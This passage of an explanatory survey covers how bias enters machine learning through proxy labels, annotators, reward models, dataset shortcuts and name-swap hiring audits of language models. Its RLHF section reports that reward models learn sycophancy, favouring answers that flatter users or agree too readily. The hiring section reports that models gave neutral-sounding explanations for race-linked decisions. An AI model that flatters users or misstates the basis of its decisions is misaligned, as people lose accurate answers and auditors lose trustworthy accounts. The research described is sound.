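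The following month, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations, which cover racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal health funding. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge (2026), an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. Individuals already had no right to sue over disparate impact under that law.

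Intent would be very hard to prove in a case like the hospital software, because it never received anyone's race and the manufacturer had an ordinary business reason for predicting cost. More of the responsibility for testing now falls on hospitals. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, gives their leaders template clauses for supplier contracts and an audit checklist to complete before buying a tool. Runquist also acknowledges that the evidence is concentrated on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

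### Arrests as a measure of crime

A second measure is harder to find for crime. Police records contain the offences that victims report and those that officers discover, and both counts depend on more than the amount of crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are impractical to measure, such as a detailed assessment of each patient's needs, from those that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes people commit.

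In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) avoided this problem for drug offences. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be fairly evenly spread, but in 2010 two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

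The researchers then gave the police records to a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold software to predict where crime would happen. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, it selected the areas with the highest predicted crime rates to receive extra patrols. If police had followed these predictions, Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

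The survey has limits as a second measure. It is national, so the map of Oakland assumes that people there use drugs at the same rate as similar people elsewhere. Some respondents will have lied, although they had less reason to hide drug use from a health survey than from the police. The survey also counts users, while some arrests may be for dealing, which could be concentrated in fewer places. Still, these problems are very unlikely to explain a difference as large as a factor of 200.

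Patrols can also make the data worse. Suppose two districts each have 10 recorded crimes a day, and an algorithm sends the first patrol to one of them because of a chance difference. Officers there notice 20% more offences, so the records show 12 crimes a day in that district and 10 in the other. The algorithm then keeps sending patrols there. After 30 days, the records show 360 crimes in the patrolled district and 300 in the other, which seems to confirm the first prediction.

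Lum and Isaac ran a simulation of this kind on the Oakland records, adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The predicted rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but not how strong one would be in a real city.

PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This answers the Oakland example well, and in giving that reason PredPol concedes the point about labels. Crimes that victims report are less affected by the feedback loop, since a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But as Lum and Isaac note, some communities report crimes less readily than others.

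A biased label also changes which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome, so the common practice of including everything available can do harm. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour itself, that person is also more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. Adding neighbourhood to the model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crimes.

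Their general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people with the same values for the model's other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Developers can calculate the first correlation from their data, but they usually have to guess the second because calculating it requires data on the true outcome. The researchers had real records of 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate who went on to commit another crime.

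*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes a related argument for separately checking whether a model predicts its intended target at all, because a model can pass a fairness test and still predict the wrong thing.

### Annotators and dialect

A label for offensive language records an annotator's opinion. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined collections of tweets labelled for training hate-speech detectors. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive". Models trained on these labels learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by others.

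The researchers then asked annotators to rate tweets in African American English, and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This doesn't prove that the informed ratings were correct, because a note about dialect could make some people reluctant to object to anything. But the words were the same, so some of the labels must have depended on what the annotators knew about the dialect. (Other researchers have since tested language models directly by changing only the dialect of a text.)

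*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends treating all annotation as measurement, where a label reflects both the property being measured and the annotator's circumstances. Hiring more annotators for each tweet won't correct a misunderstanding that most of them share.

### Ratings that train language models

Developers also use people's opinions to train large language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and this choice serves as a proxy for the quality of the answer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

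A common formula for the reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. To match those choices, the reward model has to score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher. A language model that only maximised this score would give the agreeable answer every time, so a mild preference among raters could become consistent behaviour in the model. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version of the first step, that if raters favour answers that affirm the user's position, an ideal reward model trained on their choices will too.

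There is good evidence that raters have such preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which people favoured longer answers and sycophantic ones, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. One of those studies found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found statistically significant sycophancy in all of them, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

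Raters aren't responsible for all of the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly surface features, such as wordiness, predicted which of two answers people and trained models chose. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The models had apparently learned to favor features that people slightly disliked, perhaps because those features happened to be more common in the preferred answers in their training data. Retraining on examples designed to break this link reduced the models' average skew by only 10.6%.

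Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers by following the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this because their reward model scores answers on a list of named qualities, whereas an ordinary preference label records which answer won and not why. When they penalised sycophancy, the reward became less sensitive to users' stated opinions. (Separate tools search preference data for patterns that nobody has named.)

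Testers can sometimes check for a bias toward agreement without relying on raters' labels. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, a tester can check whether the reward model prefers a reply that accepts it. Length is harder to check because some questions need a long answer and there is no independent record of how long it should be. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections for length that made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Some of those raters were probably right. But accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so a reward model that correctly stopped overvaluing length would also lose accuracy.

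## Detecting shortcuts in the data

Even when every label is correct, a model may learn to rely on what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the task. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that was meant to tell men from women in photographs of their eyes but relied mainly on mascara. Mascara would probably have worked just as well on held-back photographs from the same collection, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

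One way to look for shortcuts is to have a model predict something from information that shouldn't be enough, such as the answer to a question about a photograph it hasn't been given. If the model predicts well above chance on new examples, the data contains a signal that the people who collected it didn't intend. The tester doesn't need to know in advance what the signal is, but the result doesn't identify it or show that a model trained for the real task would use it.

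### Guessing which dataset an image came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a simple classifier could tell which dataset an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". They trained it on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images. It correctly identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing.

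Some of this was unsurprising, because one collection might have more city streets and another more countryside. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from photographs in five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

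Developers spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) again tested whether images could be matched to their source dataset, using three of these collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which pairs images with captions from across the internet; and DataComp, from a public archive of web pages called Common Crawl. A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

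A network might tell image collections apart by exploiting something trivial, such as the way each collection compresses its files. To check, Liu and He damaged all the images and trained the network again. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blurring, 75.1% with heavy noise, and 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. This should have removed most traces of compression, so the network must have been using something else as well.

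They also split a single collection at random into three fake datasets. With few enough training images, a network could memorise which fake dataset each one belonged to, but on new images it was right only about a third of the time. This control shows that the test doesn't find differences where none exist.

It is still largely unclear what the network was using. The volunteers mentioned white backgrounds in DataComp, and people and scenery in YFCC. Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four were the only combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl. Much of the signal therefore probably reflects where the pictures came from.

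A classifier can often tell which dataset a text came from even when the datasets share a source. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb are all filtered versions of Common Crawl. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier that told the three apart 74.8% of the time. Between C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right 88% of the time, while two researchers averaged 63% on the same task. Removing line breaks, bullet points and other formatting reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 72%. The remaining differences must be in the words and subjects, which suggests that small differences in filtering leave patterns that people can hardly detect.

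These marks can make a model worse at predicting text from other collections. Mansour and Heckel trained small language models on seven collections and measured their perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. On text from the DCLM-Baseline collection, the model trained on that collection scored 32.3 and the one trained on C4 scored 54.8. A model trained on an equal mixture of all seven, with no more text in total, scored 33.4.

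Mansour and Heckel call the differences "fingerprints" instead of biases so that readers won't confuse them with prejudice. The choice is sensible, because the test shows only that two collections differ. Torralba and Efros point out that determining which one is closer to the real visual world would require a dataset of that world, which could itself be biased.

### Answering with half the question

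A similar test hides part of each example and has a model predict the answer from the rest. Researchers first used it widely on natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the answer.

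Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), gave a simple classifier the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier ignored word order apart from adjacent pairs of words. It chose the right label for about 67% of the examples in SNLI and 53% in MultiNLI, two standard datasets. Guessing would be right about a third of the time in either one.

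The signal came from how the datasets were made. Crowdworkers saw a premise and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. They could easily make a sentence false by adding "not" or "nobody", so negative words became a sign of contradiction. Being vague was an easy way to write a true sentence. For a premise about a woman on a loading dock talking to two men, one worker wrote, "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Each sentence looks fine on its own and has the correct label.

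Such habits can carry over from one dataset to another. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model that had learned only from SNLI's hypotheses scored 0.625 on a different inference dataset, SICK. On a third dataset, JOCI, SNLI's patterns were almost useless, and MultiNLI's were misleading, with an AUC below 0.5. So testing a model on a second dataset will expose a shortcut only if the two datasets don't share it.

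Later dataset builders tried to remove these patterns. For example, models that see only the hypothesis do poorly on the dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). But a model that saw both sentences did hardly any better on the dataset's later, harder parts. A low score on a partial-input test means that one kind of shortcut is missing or weak, but models may still not have learned the task.

Tests for models that handle pictures and video now have the same problem. According to *MMGist* (2026), models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about scientific diagrams, without seeing the diagrams. On MMMU, which requires expert knowledge, they answered 51.2% without the images. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58% and 64% on three video benchmarks without any video. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025)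 reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro using only the list of ten possible answers, without the question or image.

The cause of a shortcut is sometimes easy to find. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model notices when a question has no answer. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, the wording alone perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, because the benchmark's creators had made the unanswerable ones by removing an option or filling in a template. The researchers ran the same check on their own dataset. A model that saw only the questions and one that saw only the images were each right 48% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

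But a model that answers correctly without the picture isn't always using a shortcut. It may have read enough biology to know what a diagram of a cell would show, or it may work out the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it could infer from the other three options that the question is about recycling, which is close to answering it properly. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that models that write out their reasoning sometimes infer the missing question, and argue that success on partial input isn't always a flaw.

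A weak classifier can be better evidence of shortcuts in a dataset than a strong model. Gururangan's word counter is too simple to infer the missing premise, so its success must come from patterns in the dataset. Gemini's success on video questions could come from such patterns, from general knowledge, or from having seen the benchmark during training.

### Testing on data from another source

If a shortcut exists in only one collection, a model that relies on it should do worse on others. Torralba and Efros trained programs to find cars in photographs and scored them by average precision, which is 100% when every photograph with a car ranks above every photograph without one. The mean score was 53.4% when the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and 27.5% when they came from another. A program trained on a collection called MSRC found hardly any cars in the other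 collections.

A drop in the score can be misleading because some test sets are easier than others. Programs trained on ImageNet to find people did better on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet (20.7%), mainly because two of the others were easy. Keeping the test images the same and varying the training data gives a fairer comparison. On ImageNet's car photographs, the program trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while those trained on other collections averaged 29.4%.

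The best-known medical example is a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network.

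Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without considering the lungs, would therefore have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A neural network could recognise the hospital in more than 99.9% of X-rays from each. Part of what identifies the hospital is visible to anyone, because radiographers often place a small metal marker beside the patient and hospitals use different markers.

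Indiana's patients, machines and diagnostic habits could all have differed, so the fall there doesn't prove that the model used the hospital as a shortcut. The researchers therefore varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one, the model improved on X-rays from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so this comparison is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the fall by itself.

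### Race in medical images

Hospitals leave visible marks on their X-rays, but neural networks can also detect information that clinicians cannot see in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's recorded race, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. These results held on images from other hospitals, so the networks weren't just recognising the equipment at one site.

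The researchers tested several simple explanations. A network could be using body size if groups differed in weight, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61, as did breast density for mammograms. Each might contribute a little, but none comes close to 0.9.

The researchers also looked for the signal in the images themselves. They filtered out fine detail in some tests and kept only fine detail in others, added noise, and hid or isolated parts of the body. The networks still predicted race well above chance across these tests, so no single region or level of detail was responsible. This rules out some easy fixes, such as cropping the image, but doesn't show what the networks were responding to.

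The hospital software that predicted patients' costs never received their race, and its developers could at least see which columns it did receive. With X-rays, leaving out the race column gives much less assurance that a network isn't using race. However, Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks specifically to predict race. A network trained to find pneumonia would be expected to use the same information only if it helped predict the pneumonia labels, so the next step is to measure whether it does.

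### Scoring attributes with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measurements in a method called G-AUDIT, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, and gives each attribute two scores. An attribute can be anything the dataset records about an example, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

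The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It uses mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label and A is the attribute. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. As an invented example, suppose that a dataset has 500 photographs of skin from a cancer clinic, 400 of them malignant, and 500 from a general clinic, 100 of them malignant. Half of all the photographs are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, so the utility is about 0.28. If half the photographs from each clinic were malignant, it would be 0. (The published method also adjusts for the number of categories, since an attribute with many categories can seem informative by chance.)

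The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts, trains a model on all but one to predict the attribute, and applies it to the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the auditor calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values across the whole dataset.

In the invented dataset, a model could predict the clinic by detecting cancer, even if the two clinics' photographs were otherwise identical. To prevent this, the auditor trains separate predictors for malignant and benign photographs. Within each set the diagnosis is the same, so it can't help predict the clinic.

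This correction is appropriate when the condition causes what appears in the input, as cancer does. When the input causes the outcome, the correction can create a false association. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who died from either wounds or disease. Among those who died, a patient without wounds is more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the population. In such cases, the auditor trains one predictor on everybody.

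They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's size has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the image. The audit first resized and cropped every photograph to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original height.

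A utility of 0.05 is large enough to matter. If half the lesions were malignant, a yes-or-no mark that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time would have about the same utility, and a network that learned to use it would gain a real advantage.

The score of 0 for skin colour means that skin colour barely helps predict the diagnosis in this dataset, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours than others. Testing for that requires comparing error rates between groups, as with face recognition.

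The method also works on text. The audit compared race, sex and clinical specialty in 5,201 short extracts from medical records, labelled for language that might stigmatise patients. Specialty had the highest utility for two of the three labelling tasks. But obstetrics and gynaecology had only female patients, and about 95% of the patients in paediatrics were Black, so a model that used specialty as a shortcut could still treat groups differently.

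In a third dataset, of intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement, such as the patient's temperature, was missing. This is unsurprising, since missing values are visible in the table, but it is useful to know because whether someone took a measurement can depend on the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition.

According to ICT&health, *npj Digital Medicine* had published the method by July 2026, and health and general news outlets covered it that summer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* quoted the senior researcher, Mathias Unberath, on how rulers in photographs can mislead a model. Cancer clinics often photograph a lesion beside a ruler to track its growth, so a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on a smartphone photograph without one. Both articles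 were favourable, but they mostly relayed the researchers' own account and cited no independent test.

G-AUDIT scores only recorded attributes, a limit the coverage didn't mention. The ISIC 2019 metadata used in the audit didn't record rulers, so the audit could have pointed indirectly to a difference between clinics, but it couldn't have found the ruler itself unless somebody had first noted which photographs contained one. Drenkow and colleagues say their procedure would automatically detect shortcuts that earlier researchers found by inspection, such as watermarks and chest drains on X-rays, but this is true only if the dataset lists them.

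### Showing that a model uses the signal

High scores for utility and detectability are a reason to investigate whether a model is biased, but they are not proof that it is. Some attributes with high scores may be good medical evidence. Age, for example, is related to the risk of skin cancer. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it to experts to decide which attributes a model should ignore.

An attribute that a model should ignore may do no harm if the model finds something better to learn from. *Answer Matching* likewise points out that a model that can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone won't necessarily do so when it also has the question.

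Inspecting a trained model can only partly show whether it relies on a shortcut. An auditor can freeze a diagnostic network, replace its last layer with a new one, and train that layer to predict an attribute such as sex. If the new layer succeeds, the network's internal values contain information about that attribute. But the original last layer may not have used that information, so this doesn't prove that the diagnoses depended on it.

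To show that a model uses a shortcut, a tester has to change the shortcut signal, leave the real evidence alone, and see whether the model's answers change. Drenkow and colleagues did this by adding an artificial marker to training images so that it agreed with the diagnosis a chosen share of the time. They then tested the trained network on images in which the marker always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the marker's utility matched the level they had measured for the year and size of the skin images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst-case estimate, because the marker was perfectly detectable and real attributes usually aren't. It shows what a network could do with a signal of that strength, but doesn't measure any existing product.

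A tester can also remove a suspected signal from the training data and retrain the model, much as Zech and colleagues did by equalising pneumonia rates. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* recommends a similar sequence for models that predict whether two proteins interact. An auditor first tests the model on an independent dataset, then forms a hypothesis about any loss of accuracy, and finally alters the data or the model to test that hypothesis.

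*SurgCheck* (2026) applied both kinds of test to a model that answers questions about images of surgery. When the researchers removed the image, the score on questions about the surgeon's action fell only from 79.4 to 72.6, which showed that the wording of the questions gave away most of the answers. When they restored the image and reworded the questions to give less away, the score fell to 29.7. If the model had been relying on the image, it should have done much better. Some of the fall may have come from the unfamiliar wording itself, since the researchers had fine-tuned the model for this kind of question, but that would also mean that the model depended heavily on the questions' phrasing.

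## Changing one detail of the input

A tester can find out whether a model responds to a particular detail, such as an applicant's name, by comparing its results for matched inputs, which differ only in that detail. Collier and Evans did something similar at St George's, but they changed sex and race together and tried only one applicant. A fuller test changes one detail at a time and repeats the comparison with many inputs. Unlike a comparison of selection rates, it rules out the explanation that one group's applicants were better qualified.

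### Identical résumés sent to employers

Social scientists developed the method to study people, and British researchers were using it by 1970. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one had a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

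Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and those with African American names about 15. The names were assigned at random, so they must have caused the difference. A white name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for African American ones.

Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors to job interviews. Two actors still differ in many ways, however carefully they are matched, and they know what the researchers are looking for. Using fictional applicants who exist only on paper avoids both problems.

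### What a name conveys besides race

A name can also suggest social class, so employers might have been reacting to that. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked birth records and found little relationship between the number of callbacks a name received and the typical education of mothers who chose it. They also varied the applicants' addresses. If employers had rejected Lakisha because they assumed she was poor, an address in a wealthy area should have helped her more than it helped Emily, but it didn't.

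The results of these checks may not apply to every list of names. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to identify names such as DaShawn and Tanisha as Black than names such as Jalen and Nia, which are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. A researcher who picks only names that everyone recognises as Black will therefore tend to pick those of less educated families. If the researcher uses names like Jalen instead, the gap may be smaller because employers don't notice the applicant's race.

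What a name suggests also varies from place to place. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (*ImplicitBBQ*, 2026) point out that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. They add that names don't consistently indicate age or class. WEAT could use names to represent old people because some names go out of fashion, but many don't.

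The uncertainty is about what to call the effect. It makes no difference to an applicant who loses an interview because of her name.

### The first tests on language models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They added names signaling race and gender to 554 résumés, then used three language models, all built on Mistral-7B, to turn the résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations into vectors. They ranked the résumés by cosine similarity to each description and tested whether each group was equally common among the closest matches.

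White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of these tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men's names were at a disadvantage in every test. These figures are shares of tests, so they don't show how large the advantages were.

The results depended heavily on how common the names were. In one version, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the two groups' shares of the population. When Wilson and Caliskan matched the frequencies differently, most tests could favour a different group. Shortening the résumés, which made the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%.

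A small set of names is risky, and later studies have used more. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Using more names averages out the peculiarities of individual names, but not traits that most names in a group share, such as being rare.

### Newer models and the opposite preference

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 chat models the role of a hiring manager. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they created four pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering them a phone interview.

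Only pairs with two different answers show which name a model prefers. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. McNemar's test compares them:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the name made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the result is about 186. Dividing the difference between the two counts by the total of 24,024 pairs gives a gap in callback rates of 2.12 percentage points. Both applicants got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs.

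The next table gives results for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number favours white or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after correction for the number of tests), and four did not clearly favour either group. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku.

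Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that it comes from the training developers add after pretraining. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from the older generation. They also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, which could matter because reasoning sometimes changed the results of the word-pairing test.

Other studies have found a preference for men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job postings and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, a man or a woman, should get the interview. Most models tended to choose the man, especially for better-paid jobs. The results may differ because these models had to choose between two people. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it didn't have to compare two people directly.

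### Interviews and pay

A model can favour women in hiring but still recommend lower pay for them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with an identical résumé, and rated the woman as more qualified, yet recommended paying her less. Some offered women about 89 cents for each dollar they offered men. An auditor who tested only the hiring decision would find only a bias against men.

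In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found a pay gap, though a smaller one. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in that of a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

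The male and female versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. The male versions had descriptions such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female ones had "empathetic" and "people manager". The researchers chose these descriptions because real résumés and references often differ in similar ways, but a higher salary for a "technical lead" isn't necessarily sex discrimination.

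They therefore varied the descriptions and the identity details separately on 300 résumés, using four models in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where the identity details had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

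Changing several details at once makes a test more realistic but harder to interpret. The model may also miss the intended signal, so it helps to check. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group, the models correctly identified at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American ones and 8% of the white ones. For the last two groups, the models mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

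Some tests also include a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored a poorly qualified applicant lower with a name than without one, whether the name was male or female. One Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either kind of name. A researcher who compared only women's names with the nameless version could mistake the effect of having any name for an effect of sex.

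### When the prompt becomes more realistic

Most of these prompts are much simpler than what an employer would write, which is a serious weakness because the missing material can affect the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-3, and instructed all of them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with a simple prompt. When the researchers added a company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

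Deleting names would not have solved the problem. In another version, the researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, represented Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory represented white ones. The models still treated the two groups differently. When asked to explain their decisions, they gave neutral-sounding reasons, so an auditor who read the explanations would not have noticed. (Derek Mobley's résumé also lists Morehouse, but this experiment didn't test Workday's software, and its bias ran in the opposite direction to the one he alleges.)

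A college also suggests prestige and region. To find out whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal values of the open models. They averaged each model's values over texts about each racial group, took the difference between the two averages as the direction for race, and moved the model's values to the midpoint along that direction. This resembles the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors. The texts had nothing to do with the colleges, yet the edit significantly reduced the gap between the colleges, so at least some of that gap was probably due to race. With similar edits for sex, every gap they measured fell below 2.5 percentage points. The edits lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than 0.5% for two of the models, but by up to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

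A model that passed someone else's test with a shorter prompt may still be unfair when an employer uses it, so the employer should test it with the actual prompt and job description.

### The same meaning in another dialect

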